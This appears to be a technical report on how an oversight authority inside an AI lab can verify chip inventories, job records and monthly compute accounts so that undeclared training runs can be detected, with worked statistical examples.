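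Knowing which chips exist is easier than knowing which ones are connected. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that existing management software already gives a cooperative operator detailed information about its cluster's configuration. No single device holds all of this information, since a server's host processor has data on its own connections and a network switch only on the devices plugged into it. The authority can map the cluster by collecting and combining the connection lists from every switch. Any cable that leads to a device missing from the register is worth investigating. However, operators control this software, and O'Gara and colleagues are unsure whether it could be secured against tampering.

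Signed answers from the network equipment would help. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* explains that the switch trays linking chips together in GB200 systems can already prove their identity and firmware over the management network. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, also from NVIDIA, extends this to several of the company's network cards. But each answer covers only one device, so an authority can confirm that a switch is genuine and runs the expected firmware but still has to work out from ordinary connection lists which chips the switch joins.

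Signed proof of a whole cluster's membership remains a proposal. O'Gara and colleagues discuss two designs. In a "fixed set", chips could communicate at high speed only with a group chosen in advance. Under an "adjustable cap", each chip would check the identity of other chips before exchanging data, and a trusted body would set how many chips each one could connect to. Both designs would have to allow for regular replacement of failed parts, which is harder with a fixed set. The proposed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) also calls for accelerators to authenticate each other before exchanging data. For rented machines, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes recognising an individual chip from small timing differences, without the manufacturer's keys.

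*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware governance mechanisms by readiness. Physical inspection is deployable now, and chip registries could follow with ordinary engineering, but attestation that would withstand a state with physical access to the chips still needs research. For a lab starting this year, most of the work will be done by people checking accelerators in person against an inventory.

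### How many servers to check

At ten minutes each, inspecting all 12,500 servers would take over 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. A random sample takes far less time. Suppose a share p of the register's entries is wrong. One random check finds a correct entry with probability 1 − p, and n independent checks find nothing but correct entries with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

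1 − (1 − p)^n

To reach a chosen detection probability d, the authority needs

n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − p)

If 1% of entries are wrong, a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong entry requires ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or 299, random checks. At ten minutes each, they take about 50 hours.

| Share of entries wrong | Servers affected | Chip-hours a month | Run that would fit (FLOP) | Checks for 95% detection |
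|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 625 | 3.6 million | 5e24 | 59 |
| 1% | 125 | 720,000 | 1e24 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 12 or 13 | 72,000 | 1e23 | 2,995 |

The formula allows for picking the same server twice. If the authority never repeats a server, it needs slightly fewer checks, about 295 at 1% and about 2,700 at 0.1%.

If 1% or more of the register's entries were wrong, a sample of 300 would probably have revealed an error, but a register that passes this check could still contain some. The check is adequate for a lab worried about runs of 1e24 FLOP, but it could easily miss the accelerators used for a run of 1e23. Shavit found the same relationship in a scheme that would inspect chips for stored traces of training, where inspectors must sample more chips to detect smaller runs.

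The calculation also assumes that a check always recognises a wrong entry. If inspectors only read labels and miss half of the errors, the effective share falls from 1% to 0.5%, and they need about 600 checks. The authority should draw servers individually rather than by rack. Checking all four servers in each of 75 racks also makes 300 checks, but if the 125 wrong entries fill 32 racks, this finds any of them only just over half the time. The authority should also make the draw itself and announce the result shortly before the visit.

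### Why the sample must also come from the floor plan

Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors confirm the presence of a random sample of the chips they expect to find. Because the sample is drawn from the register, this tests whether registered machines exist but cannot detect unregistered ones. If the hall also held 125 unregistered servers, the authority could check all 12,500 entries in the register without finding one. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Avellar and Grunewald note that early safeguards relied heavily on inspecting facilities, which contributed to the failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme.

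The authority therefore needs a second sample, drawn from physical positions in the hall. It numbers every position where a server could stand, including those marked empty, picks positions at random, and checks whether any server it finds there is in the register. If the hall has room for 12,800 servers and 125 positions hold unregistered ones, p is 0.98%, and about 306 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. An unregistered server deserves more attention than a registered one that is missing, because the hardware is there and somebody may be using it.

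Inspectors may be able to count the servers in every rack instead of sampling racks. The example cluster has 3,125 racks of four servers each, so at 30 seconds per rack, one inspector could count all the servers in 26 hours. Opening servers and checking identities takes longer, so the authority can count every server but check identities on only a sample. At a distant site, inspectors can direct a staff member with a camera over live video, choosing the racks as they go.

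The floor plan may also be incomplete. It usually comes from the operator, and a storeroom or neighbouring hall that it omits cannot be selected, just as an unregistered server could not be selected in the first sample. Before sampling positions from the plan, the authority should compare it with the building's drawings, the lease and the delivery addresses on the invoices, and then walk through the site to check for locked doors that the plan does not show.

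## Collecting job records that can be trusted

After counting the chips, the authority has to find out who used each one, when, and for what. Its main source is the scheduler's record of every job. Many research clusters run Slurm, a free scheduler from supercomputing. Others run Kubernetes, a general system for running software across many machines, and some developers write their own schedulers. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a scheduler that the company built on Kubernetes to train Beam, its first open-weight model.

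### How a scheduler handles a job

Slurm's *Job Launch Design Guide* explains what happens when someone submits a job:

1. The user asks for a number of machines and usually supplies a script to run on them. The request carries the user's ID.
2. The controller, Slurm's central program, passes the request through any plug-ins that the operator has installed, which can change it.
3. The controller checks that the user may make the request and returns a job number.
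4. If the job has the highest priority, the controller chooses machines for it, interrupting less important jobs if necessary. Otherwise the job waits in the queue.
5. The controller issues a signed credential that lists the machines, and a program on each machine starts the work.
6. When the job finishes, runs out of time or someone cancels it, the machines stop any remaining processes and report back.

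Slurm can store a record for each job and for each step within it. These records show which machines the controller allocated, not what they computed. A job that holds 64 servers for a day gets much the same record whether it trains a model, serves customers or hangs.

To run a job in Kubernetes, a user or program sends a central server the description of a pod, a group of containers that run together on one machine. Kubernetes' *Auditing* explains that the server can log who made each request, when and from where, but logs nothing unless the operator supplies a policy file, which also sets the level of detail. At the "Metadata" level, the authority would learn that someone created a pod but not which program it ran or how many chips it requested, so it should ask for a level that includes the full request.

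The authority needs eight facts about each job, and Slurm has no dedicated field for some of them. The table draws on the field list in the manual for *sacct*, the Slurm command that prints job records.

| What the authority needs | Where Slurm keeps it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | User name | Several people may share an account |
| Project | Account, or an optional free-text key | Staff often choose it themselves |
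| Start and end | Start and end times | A restarted job has several of each |
| Chips | List of machines and allocated resources | The operator must configure Slurm to track accelerators |
| Program image | Path to the container | The contents can change while the path stays the same |
| Code version | No field, though Slurm can store the job's script | The script may only call code kept elsewhere |
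| Data | No field | The authority needs storage logs or a label |
| Person or AI agent that started it | User name only | An agent may use a researcher's account |

A submission plug-in can fill these gaps. It can refuse any job submitted without a register number or a stated reason for having none. It can also add to each job's record the code version, a fingerprint of the program image and the pointer to the launching agent that Dean and Larsen propose. Slurm has free-form fields for such labels, but according to its *sacctmgr* manual, a job's owner can rewrite most of them after the job has ended. The plug-in should therefore send the authority a separate copy of the labels when the user submits the job.

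### The coverage test

The coverage test looks for chips that were working when no job held them. It has five steps:

1. Collect an activity reading from every chip at short, regular intervals. On a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 chips, the infrastructure company behind Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) did this every 30 seconds.
2. Mark a chip as busy when its readings stay above the idle level for, say, five minutes.
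3. Convert the job records into a list of the times when each chip belonged to a job.
4. Subtract those times from the busy times. What remains is a list of gaps.
5. Group gaps that start and stop together, and add up their chip-hours.

The grouping helps the authority decide where to look first. If 64 servers all became busy at 21:04 with no recorded job, they were probably working on the same thing. If the same number of chip-hours is scattered across the month in ten-minute pieces, poor record-keeping is the more likely cause. A chip that sent no readings counts as unknown, not idle.

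The authority can easily create false gaps by asking for the wrong records. By default, Slurm prints only jobs since midnight on the current cluster, and only the latest run of a job that has restarted. If a job restarted 20 times, the printout omits the first 20 runs, and the computing done in them looks like work without a job. The "duplicates" option includes them.

Some job records are missing or wrong. According to Slurm's *Accounting and Resource Limits*, the controller queues records while the database is down and drops them once the queue is full. One setting turns off job records. Slurm also has a repair tool for "runaway" jobs, whose records never closed properly. The tool sets the end time to the latest of three earlier times, including the job's start, so a job that ran for four days can have a recorded length of zero.

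The table shows what a month's gaps might look like on the example cluster. The quantities are invented, except for the length of the test after repair, which is taken from Reflection AI. Its test stresses a machine's chips and network for up to two and a half hours before the machine returns to service.

| Reason for the gap | Servers and time | Chip-hours | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|---|
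| Tests after repair | 400 for 2.5 hours | 8,000 | Repair tickets |
| Stress tests on new servers | 200 for 3 days | 115,200 | Installation schedule |
| Machines reserved outside the scheduler for a network upgrade | 40 for 10 days | 76,800 | Change request and its approval |
| Interactive work on development machines | 90, busy a quarter of the month | 129,600 | Login and process records |
| Processes that kept running after their job ended | 1,500 for half an hour | 6,000 | Process lists |
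| A job record with the wrong end time | 25 for 4 days | 19,200 | The controller's own log |
| No explanation yet | 24 for 9 days | 41,472 | Interviews, disk contents |

The gaps come to about 396,000 chip-hours, or 0.55% of the month's total. The unexplained part would be enough for a run of 6e22 FLOP, so the authority should follow it up. It should also be careful with the explained parts, because login records show who was using the development machines but not what they were doing, and the 129,600 chip-hours on those machines are enough for a run of 1.8e23 FLOP.

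Long interactive sessions are a problem even when the scheduler records them. An engineer can use Slurm to reserve eight servers for a week and work on them from a command line. The coverage test finds no gap, because a job held the chips throughout, but the record may show only that someone had a shell open. The authority could cap the length of such sessions or require a register label for any that last more than a day.

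The test also needs to include spare machines. Reflection AI's main job used 16 of the 18 machines in each rack, and the other two ran lower-priority work until they were needed to replace a failed machine. If the example cluster kept the same proportion in reserve, its spare machines would contain 11,000 chips, which could supply 8 million chip-hours a month.

No lab has published results from a coverage test, so the test's false-alarm rate is unknown. An authority could spend the first month or two tracing every gap to learn how many harmless ones to expect.

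### Rebuilding runs from jobs

Even when every job has a record, the authority has to work out which jobs belong to the same run, because the register lists runs rather than jobs. Reflection AI pre-trained Beam on 6,144 chips for 21.9 days and recovered from interruptions 103 times, about once every five hours. Lablup cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes. At that failure rate per chip, a 29-day run would break into about 1,400 pieces on the whole example cluster and about 15 on 1,000 chips.

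Training stages divide a run further. After pre-training, Beam went through further training on selected data, then reinforcement learning, then a distillation stage that merged several specialised models. The reinforcement learning took about four weeks on roughly 10,500 chips, about 80% of which ran inference. During those weeks the team resized the part of the job that updated the weights, using five configurations. Anyone who judged these jobs by size and type would see a large inference service next to a training job that kept changing.

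Slurm's own identifiers link some of the pieces. A job that restarts automatically keeps its number, and each attempt gets a separate code called a SLUID. A job that somebody submits again by hand gets a new number, so the authority needs other links:

- **Checkpoints** are the best evidence. If one job loads a checkpoint that another job wrote, the second continues the first. Staff often copy or convert checkpoints, so the authority should compare fingerprints of the contents as well as file names.
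- **Code** is a good link when teams are disciplined. Reflection AI kept one branch of its code for the run and built one program image for every job, debugging session and relaunch. The team did add fixes to the branch before the last fifth of the run, so even here a search for identical code could split the run in two.
- **Data** is weaker, because many unrelated teams may train on the same dataset.
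- **Timing** can support another link. On Lablup's cluster, the typical automatic retry began 11 minutes after the previous attempt. A job of the same size that starts 11 minutes after another ends is probably a retry.

The authority can link jobs by checkpoint first, then add any job that matches on at least two of the weaker features. Suppose the example cluster's records list twelve jobs under three owners, each using 1,024 chips for 42 hours. Each job comes to 43,000 chip-hours, or 6e22 FLOP, which is below the 1e23 threshold for reviewing further training. According to storage logs, every job after the first loaded the previous job's last checkpoint. The twelve jobs are therefore one run of 516,000 chip-hours, or 7.3e23 FLOP, which should have gone to review after the second job.

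The authority should trace each job back through its parents, add up the compute along that line, and treat each branch as a separate run. Hundreds of teams may start from the same base model, so a program that joins all jobs with a common ancestor would report most of the lab's work as one run.

The opposite error is to attribute all the work done on a cluster during a training run to that run. Beam's 21.9 days include 1.7 days when Reflection AI used the cluster for other purposes. On 6,144 chips, that is about 250,000 chip-hours of other work. An authority that multiplied chips by days would have counted those hours as part of the run and not asked about them.

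### Can an overseer detect a deliberately divided run?

Seferis and Fist argue that an overseer can probably detect a training run that someone has split up to avoid review. They were writing about regulators and cloud companies, but most of the five assumptions their argument depends on are easier to satisfy inside a lab.

| Assumption | Inside a lab |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training | The authority has a short list of clusters |
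| Providers can record each workload's compute, duration and network traffic | The operator can, but the authority needs the data directly |
| Providers know who their customers are | The lab knows its staff, though shared accounts and agents complicate this |
| Providers report large workloads to each other or to a central body | The authority is the central body, but it needs a separate agreement for rented machines |
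| The developer wants to finish a frontier model within about 18 months | True of large runs, but irrelevant to fine-tuning that takes hours |

Their method first sorts workloads by comparing each one's total operations, operations per second and traffic between machines with a threshold for each. A workload that exceeds all three thresholds is classed as training, and one that exceeds only one or two is classed as potentially training. Because a training run can be split into several smaller workloads, the threshold for total operations should be well below the legal one. They suggest 1e24 operations where the legal threshold is 1e26.

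The method then adds up all of a customer's potential training workloads that ran one after another, as well as those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined compute or speed passes the threshold, someone inspects the workloads. Splitting a run does not change the total, so the method still detects it. Seferis and Fist similarly argue that disguising a workload can add activity but cannot remove the computation and communication that training needs.

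The argument is sound for large runs, but the paper doesn't test it on any data and acknowledges that public datasets of cloud workloads don't represent frontier training. The paper also accepts many false alarms because only a few companies can afford frontier training. Accepting many false alarms would not work inside a lab, where ordinary research involves a lot of training. A team using 2,000 chips for small experiments would pass a total of 1e24 FLOP in 15 days without doing anything that needed declaring. The authority can avoid this by adding up the compute of jobs that share a checkpoint lineage rather than an owner.

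Seferis and Fist identify one case where their method would fail, which is when the parts of a run train at the same time but exchange almost no data. The experiments they cite cut communication by a factor of about 500, but only on four eight-chip servers and with models of up to 1 billion parameters. They expect the remaining traffic to be detectable at frontier scale. The parts must also eventually be combined into one model, so an internal authority can find such a run by looking for the job that combines them, which has to read all of their checkpoints.

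### Traces outside the scheduler

Training also leaves evidence in systems that the scheduler does not control. Different teams or companies often run these systems, so a false job record is unlikely to match the evidence in all of them.

| Trace | What it can show | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints in storage | That training took place, how often it saved, and who owns the files | Staff delete old checkpoints to save space |
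| Dataset reads | Which data a job loaded and when it started | The machines may already hold a copy |
| Experiment trackers, which plot a run's progress | The run's name, settings and number of steps | The team may not use one |
| Budget codes | Which project paid | One code may cover a whole department |
| Launch plans and on-call rotas | That people expected a long, important run | Small runs don't need them |

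Checkpoints are especially informative because of their size. Beam has 501 billion parameters, so its weights alone take about 1 terabyte at two bytes each. A full pre-training checkpoint was 7.7 terabytes, because training also needs more precise copies of the weights and running statistics about each one. A job that only serves the model does not need to write such a file. The authority could ask the storage team for a monthly list of every folder that received more than a terabyte of new files, then try to match each folder to a run. This would miss fine-tuning methods that train only a small set of added weights, whose checkpoints can be tiny.

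Lablup showed that storage traffic alone can reveal training. It counted a save whenever writes across the cluster exceeded 20 gigabytes per second, and found 523 saves in 55 days. During the main phase, saves came every 2.2 hours, with a standard deviation of about five minutes. This was an easy case because one large job dominated the cluster. If hundreds of jobs were writing at once, the authority would need storage logs that separate traffic by job or folder.

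Reads are harder to interpret. When a session started on Lablup's cluster, each machine loaded about 200 gigabytes over 25 minutes. Storage traffic then fell to almost nothing because the machines kept the data in memory. If the authority checked the storage system in the middle of such a run, it could wrongly conclude that no training was under way.

### Who can change the records

All of these comparisons depend on records that somebody may be able to edit. In Slurm, a job's owner can change its comment and the exit code that indicates whether it succeeded. Slurm also has a command that overwrites a finished job's recorded resources, such as its number of chips, and the original value is lost. Administrators can delete records too, and anyone with the database's password can access its contents directly. Slurm keeps a list of administrative transactions, but it stores that list in the same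 database.

The usual protection is an append-only copy, where the operator can add entries but nobody can change or delete old ones. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the one before it, so that if an entry is later altered, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. The copy should be on a machine that the authority controls and should receive each record within minutes. The authority can compare it with the live database once a week. A changed comment is usually harmless, but if the chip count for a finished job has changed from 512 to 64, the operator needs to explain why. The copy also protects against routine deletion, since Slurm can purge old records automatically and archives them only if the operator has turned archiving on.

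Kubernetes can send its audit log directly to an outside server. By default, it buffers up to 10,000 events and drops any that arrive while the buffer is full, so the authority should also read the counter of dropped events. A stricter mode refuses any request that the server fails to log on arrival. For this to work, the lab's audit policy has to include the arrival stage, which the sample policy in the documentation skips.

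Forwarding tools can also leave gaps. ClusterCockpit, a monitoring system that can collect job records from Slurm, catches up on missed jobs after an outage but may lose the resource allocations of jobs that finished in the meantime. The coverage test needs those allocations. Slurm numbers its jobs in sequence, so the authority can check its copy for missing records. If the copy goes from job 48,210 to job 48,212, the authority can ask what happened to job 48,211.

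The chip readings should reach the authority by a different route from the job records. If one administrator can edit both, the coverage test shows only that the two agree. On Lablup's cluster, five organisations, including the storage supplier and the model's developer, fed their measurements into a shared system. They built it to diagnose faults, but an arrangement like this would also make it harder for any one organisation to alter past measurements unnoticed.

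A lab may instead offer the authority a monthly summary, such as a table of chip-hours by team and purpose. Even an accurate summary leaves out the details that these tests use. The authority needs start times and machine names to match jobs to busy chips, and checkpoint paths to link one job to the next. In a summary, the twelve linked jobs in the earlier example would be counted in three teams' ordinary research totals, and whoever prepared the table would already have decided that they were unrelated.

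## Balancing the compute account

With a chip count and its own copy of the job records, the authority can test whether the two agree. Once a month it takes the cluster's capacity, subtracts every use it knows about, and looks at what remains:

capacity = declared runs + smaller experiments + inference + evaluation and safety work + idle and broken time + unexplained compute

Unexplained compute includes any unrecorded work and the errors in all the other entries. The balance gives less information than the coverage test about where and when something happened, but it also covers hours for which the authority has neither a job record nor a chip reading.

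Baker and colleagues point out that earlier writers used "compute accounting" to mean an estimate of how much compute one customer consumed. A lab could have such an estimate for every team without ever comparing the total with its capacity.

### Filling in the entries

Each chip-hour must go into exactly one entry, so the account needs rules for classifying them. Reinforcement learning often causes confusion because it contains so much inference. Dean and Larsen count a model's attempts during reinforcement learning as internal inference, along with evaluations and coding agents. An authority looking for undeclared runs should instead count those attempts as part of the training run they belong to. About 80% of the chips in Beam's reinforcement learning ran inference, so counting those chips separately would make the run look a fifth of its real size.

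Labs with several kinds of chip also need a common unit. Dean and Larsen's sample log lists NVIDIA's H100 and GB200, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium2, and the two suggest converting all chips to something like H100-equivalents. The simplest conversion rate is the ratio of peak arithmetic rates. NVIDIA's B200 has about 2.3 times the peak of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so one hour on a B200 would count as 2.3 H100-hours. But the right rate depends on the job. An H200 has the same peak as an H100 but about 40% more memory bandwidth, which helps more with generating text than with pre-training.

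If the authority and the lab convert chip-hours at different rates, the account can show a shortfall when no compute is missing. Suppose the lab adds 10,000 B200s, which supply 7.2 million chip-hours a month, and uses them only for inference. If the authority counts each B200-hour as 2.3 H100-hours but the inference team reports it as 2.0, about 2.2 million H100-equivalent hours will appear to be missing each month. The authority can avoid this by keeping a separate balance in chip-hours for each chip type and converting only the remainders to FLOP.

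Idle time needs the most care. Dean and Larsen define it as compute that is switched off or unused, and list spare machines kept ready, downtime, and new racks not yet in service. The table uses invented quantities to show how the example cluster could reach 4.9 million idle chip-hours in a month.

| Kind of idle time | Assumed amount | Chip-hours (million) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed machines | 200 servers all month | 1.15 | Repair tickets, inspection |
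| Spares kept ready | 300 servers all month | 1.73 | Chip readings at the idle level |
| Maintenance shutdown | The other 12,000 servers for 8 hours | 0.77 | Readings stop everywhere at once |
| Waiting between jobs | 1,750 chips on average | 1.26 | Scheduler records and chip readings |

Failed machines are the weakest part of this entry, because they often send no readings. If the operator falsely reported all 200 servers as broken and the authority accepted the claim, the servers could complete a run of 1.6e24 FLOP. An inspector can visit a random sample of them, along with any server listed as under repair for three months in a row.

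The authority can also count idle time twice. During a training job, chips often wait for data or for a failed machine to return. If the authority takes job hours from the scheduler and idle hours from chip readings, it counts this waiting time in both entries. If chips in declared runs wait 3% of the time, the double count is about 1.1 million chip-hours in the example month below, enough to cancel the whole remainder. The safest rule is to count waiting time as part of the job that holds the chip, and to count a chip as idle only when no job holds it.

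### A month on the example cluster

The next table shows a compute account for a hypothetical month. If the cluster divided its compute in the same proportions as OpenAI's 2024 spending, final training runs would use 5 million chip-hours. Declared runs use far more than that because the lab's declaration rule also covers large experiments, post-training, and models it never releases. The last column shows how much training each entry's chip-hours could support at 40% utilisation.

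| Entry | Chip-hours (million) | 2% error (million) | Training that would fit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared runs | 38 | 0.76 | 5.4e25 |
| Smaller experiments | 14 | 0.28 | 2.0e25 |
| Inference | 12 | 0.24 | 1.7e25 |
| Evaluation and safety work | 2 | 0.04 | 2.8e24 |
| Idle and broken time | 4.9 | 0.10 | 7.0e24 |
| Unexplained compute | 1.1 | | 1.6e24 |
| Capacity | 72 | | 1.0e26 |

The unexplained 1.1 million chip-hours are 1.5% of capacity. They are enough for a training run of about 1.6e24 FLOP, which is above the 1e24 FLOP threshold for full review, but they could also just be measurement error.

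To see which is more likely, suppose that each of the five known uses has a standard error of 2%, that these errors are independent, and that the capacity figure is exact. Independent errors partly cancel, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.76² + 0.28² + 0.24² + 0.04² + 0.10²) = 0.85 million chip-hours

The remainder is therefore only 1.3 standard errors from zero. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a lab with no undeclared training runs would have a remainder at least this large about one month in ten.

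To limit false alarms to 5% of months without a hidden run, an authority would investigate remainders above 1.4 million chip-hours. A hidden run would have a 95% chance of pushing the remainder above that level only if it used about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 4e24 FLOP. The check would therefore not reliably detect runs a quarter of that size, which a lab may want to review.

Measuring declared runs more accurately would reduce the combined error most, because they are the largest entry and contribute 80% of the variance. Reducing their error from 2% to 0.5% would lower the combined error to 0.43 million, and the same remainder would then be 2.6 standard errors from zero. Scheduler records give start and end times to the second, so an error of 0.5% seems achievable where the records are complete.

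Repeating the balance every month also helps. Over twelve months, monthly remainders of 1.1 million chip-hours add up to 13.2 million. If the monthly errors are independent, the standard error grows only with the square root of the number of months, to 2.9 million, so the total is about 4.5 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a total that large about four times in a million. But this test takes a year, and the undeclared run may have finished in the first week.

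A faster method is to balance each hall separately. Suppose the cluster fills ten equal halls with the same mix of work, and the 2% errors are independent within each. The combined error for one hall is then 0.085 million chip-hours. If all 1.1 million missing chip-hours are in one hall, its remainder is 13 standard errors from zero after a single month. This works because a training run normally needs chips close together on a fast network. Balancing by hall would not help with small amounts of missing time spread evenly over the building, but those are more likely to come from poor records than from a training run.

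### Errors that do not average out

The twelve-month calculation assumes that the errors vary at random, but many accounting errors repeat in the same direction. If the lab returned 700 chips to a supplier and the authority never removed them from its list, the authority would overstate capacity by about 0.5 million chip-hours every month. After a year, the account would wrongly show about 6 million chip-hours as missing.

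Let r be the monthly remainder, σ the random error in a month, and b the standard error of a bias that stays the same from month to month. After n months, the remainder's distance from zero in standard errors is

n × r / √(n × σ² + n² × b²)

As n grows, this approaches an upper limit of r / b. With r = 1.1, σ = 0.85 and b = 0.5, twelve months give about 2.0 standard errors instead of 4.5, and waiting longer cannot raise the figure above 2.2.

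A bias that overcounts idle or declared chip-hours is worse than one that undercounts them, because it can hide undeclared work. Double-counting 0.5 million idle chip-hours a month would make room for a run of 7e23 FLOP every month without affecting the balance. The authority can look for such biases by recounting the chips and by measuring the same entry from two sources, such as the scheduler's hours for a declared run and the timestamps in that run's training log. Collecting more months of the same records will not reveal a mistake that is in all of them.

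### Checking entries against the work they produced

Even if the unexplained remainder were zero, the 14 million chip-hours attributed to smaller experiments could include 2e25 FLOP of mislabelled training, or about 20 runs of 1e24 FLOP. The remainder is 1.1 million chip-hours, less than a tenth of the 14 million.

One way to test an entry is to ask whether the work it produced justifies the hours charged to it. Baker and colleagues describe three versions of this. The authority can assume that declared work ran efficiently, estimate the number of operations from physical measurements such as power, or check that the chips' physical behaviour matches the declared job. The first needs only job records and training logs. It calculates the chip-hours that the declared work should have taken:

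chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Suppose the logged compute of the declared runs totals 4.9e25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, those runs would need 34.4 million chip-hours, but the account lists 38 million for them. The extra 3.6 million would be enough for another 5e24 FLOP of undeclared training. But the declared runs may instead have achieved only 36% utilisation, which would explain the whole difference.

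Baker and colleagues regard this ambiguity as the central difficulty. A chip's utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the software. There are also two ways to calculate it. Training programs often recompute intermediate results to save memory, so counting every operation the chip performs gives a higher figure than counting only those the model needs. If the authority takes one figure from the chip and the other from the training log, the two will differ even if the lab is honest.

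Assuming a high utilisation makes it hard to hide work inside a declared run, but it also makes honest teams look suspicious. Baker and colleagues note that training commonly reaches about 50%. If the authority assumed 50% for the example month, the declared work would account for only 27.5 million of the 38 million chip-hours, and an honest lab would have to explain the other 10.5 million. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a utilisation that is achievable in practice and helping the operator reach it. An authority inside the lab can also compare each run with earlier ones that used the same model design and chips.

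The check is weaker for inference. Suppose the lab generated 10.7 trillion tokens with a model that has 200 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, that is 4.3e24 FLOP. At 10% utilisation, this work would take all 12 million chip-hours in the inference entry. At 20%, it would take only 6 million, and the lab could have used the rest for 8.5e24 FLOP of training. Either utilisation rate could be right, because inference speed depends heavily on how many requests a server handles at once and how quickly customers expect answers. For smaller experiments, the lab may not have declared any operations to put into the formula.

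Baker and colleagues conclude that measurements taken from outside the chips are most suitable when it matters little if a small fraction of compute goes undeclared. They expect that fraction to matter more over time, because models need less and less compute to reach a given capability while clusters keep growing. On a cluster ten times the size of the example, an unexplained 1.5% of compute would be 1.6e25 FLOP.

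The Joint Research Centre study by Erben and colleagues also separates checking declared runs from looking for undeclared ones, but from a regulator's position. It discusses checking whether the hardware and parameter methods agree, which is useful only after somebody has declared a run for them to estimate. It also discusses protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters, which can reveal a run that nobody declared. Baker and colleagues put more weight on accounting for every use of a known data centre, which is closer to what an internal authority needs. A regulator who sees only the runs that companies report would need far more access to do this.

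### Publishing an audited account

Dean and Larsen's detailed proposal would use compute accounting to slow the development of more capable models by limiting the share of compute that AI companies spend on it. Outsiders would need to check that share, and Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides the check into two parts. Auditors must confirm that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation, and that no compute is in use outside their view. The first part addresses undeclared runs hidden under a false description, and the second addresses those missing from the records.

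The first step is to **log** every workload in a database with its chip-hours, chip type, time window and user. Research entries also list code and datasets. Inference entries give the model, the number of tokens, whether the output feeds into training, and a transcript unless the company has agreed not to keep the customer's data. Entries for monitoring systems identify the workloads being monitored. The scheme doesn't require research entries to name a model, so an authority using it to find undeclared runs should also require the starting checkpoint.

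**Classification** uses a mixture of AI and human reviewers to decide which workloads improve capabilities. Dean and Larsen count any work with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. They admit that the boundary is hard to define and argue that its exact position matters little, provided companies can't use "non-capabilities" compute to make large capability gains. Their illustration of a finished account looks like this:

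| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results feeding into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The categories differ from the ones an authority needs. The 64% would include declared runs, undeclared runs and small experiments, so even if every line of the published account were correct, an authority could not tell from it whether the register is complete.

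The company might publish its compute allocation every two weeks, along with its method, its chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate, and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. Dean and Larsen propose first putting the disclosure in the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53, then moving it to financial filings or a new regulation with stronger penalties for false statements.

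The random draw is worth copying. At 4% of the example cluster's compute, non-capabilities research would take 2.9 million chip-hours. If someone had recorded a run of 1e24 FLOP in that category as a single project, 30 independent draws would almost certainly select it, and a run of 1e23 FLOP would have a 52% chance of being selected. Among the 14 million chip-hours of smaller experiments, 30 draws would have a 79% chance of selecting a run of 1e24 FLOP and a 14% chance of selecting a run of 1e23 FLOP. The reviewer would still have to recognise the selected run from the project's description.

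In the last step, the **audit**, a third party verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak for verifying a slowdown, because a company under pressure to keep up with rivals would have strong reasons to evade it. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure.

### What a 6% error would mean

The 6% is an estimate based on argument, not on completed audits whose results were checked against the truth. It applies to a process that Dean and Larsen are still proposing. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

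The estimate also has to cover more than mistakes in adding up hours. Two of the evasions that worry them most are using outside compute and misclassifying capabilities work. A company can do either without explicitly lying, so they want it to state specifically that it is doing neither. Neither evasion would show up in the balance, so any limit on the total error depends on how well auditors can examine what individual workloads did and trace work done elsewhere. Those are the hardest parts to measure, and an authority should establish its own error rate for them before relying on 6%.

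An error of that size may be acceptable for Dean and Larsen's purpose. They model a 15% cap on capabilities research and roughly estimate that it would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AIs doing AI research drive very rapid progress. If a company reported 15% and the true figure were 21%, it would still be using less than a third of the 66% in their unrestricted example, which includes the 2% of customer inference that feeds into training.

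Six percent is too much for finding undeclared runs. On the example cluster, it is 4.3 million chip-hours, or about 6e24 FLOP, which is enough for six runs at the full-review threshold. If the 6% applied only to the 64% of compute spent on capabilities research, it would still be 2.8 million chip-hours, or 4e24 FLOP.

### Giving auditors the access of an employee

One way to reduce the error is to let auditors see the original records. The AI Futures Project, the research group that also published Dean and Larsen's proposal, suggested this in August 2026 in *How to pace the US frontier*. The paper proposes third-party auditors "with extensive internal access" who would work like privileged employees. They would check that compute reported as serving customers really served customers, and that the company was not training on data from that service. The paper suggests that if the government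 were willing to impose harsh penalties, interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough, though the group would prefer to have auditors as well.

Under the proposal, auditors also need to verify only two large categories of compute use, not identify every research job. It sets minimum shares, for example 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research. If auditors can confirm that the lab met both minimums, any other work has to fit into the remaining 5%. On the example cluster, however, 5% is 3.6 million chip-hours, enough for 5e24 FLOP, so a lab that met both minimums could still fit in five runs of 1e24 FLOP.

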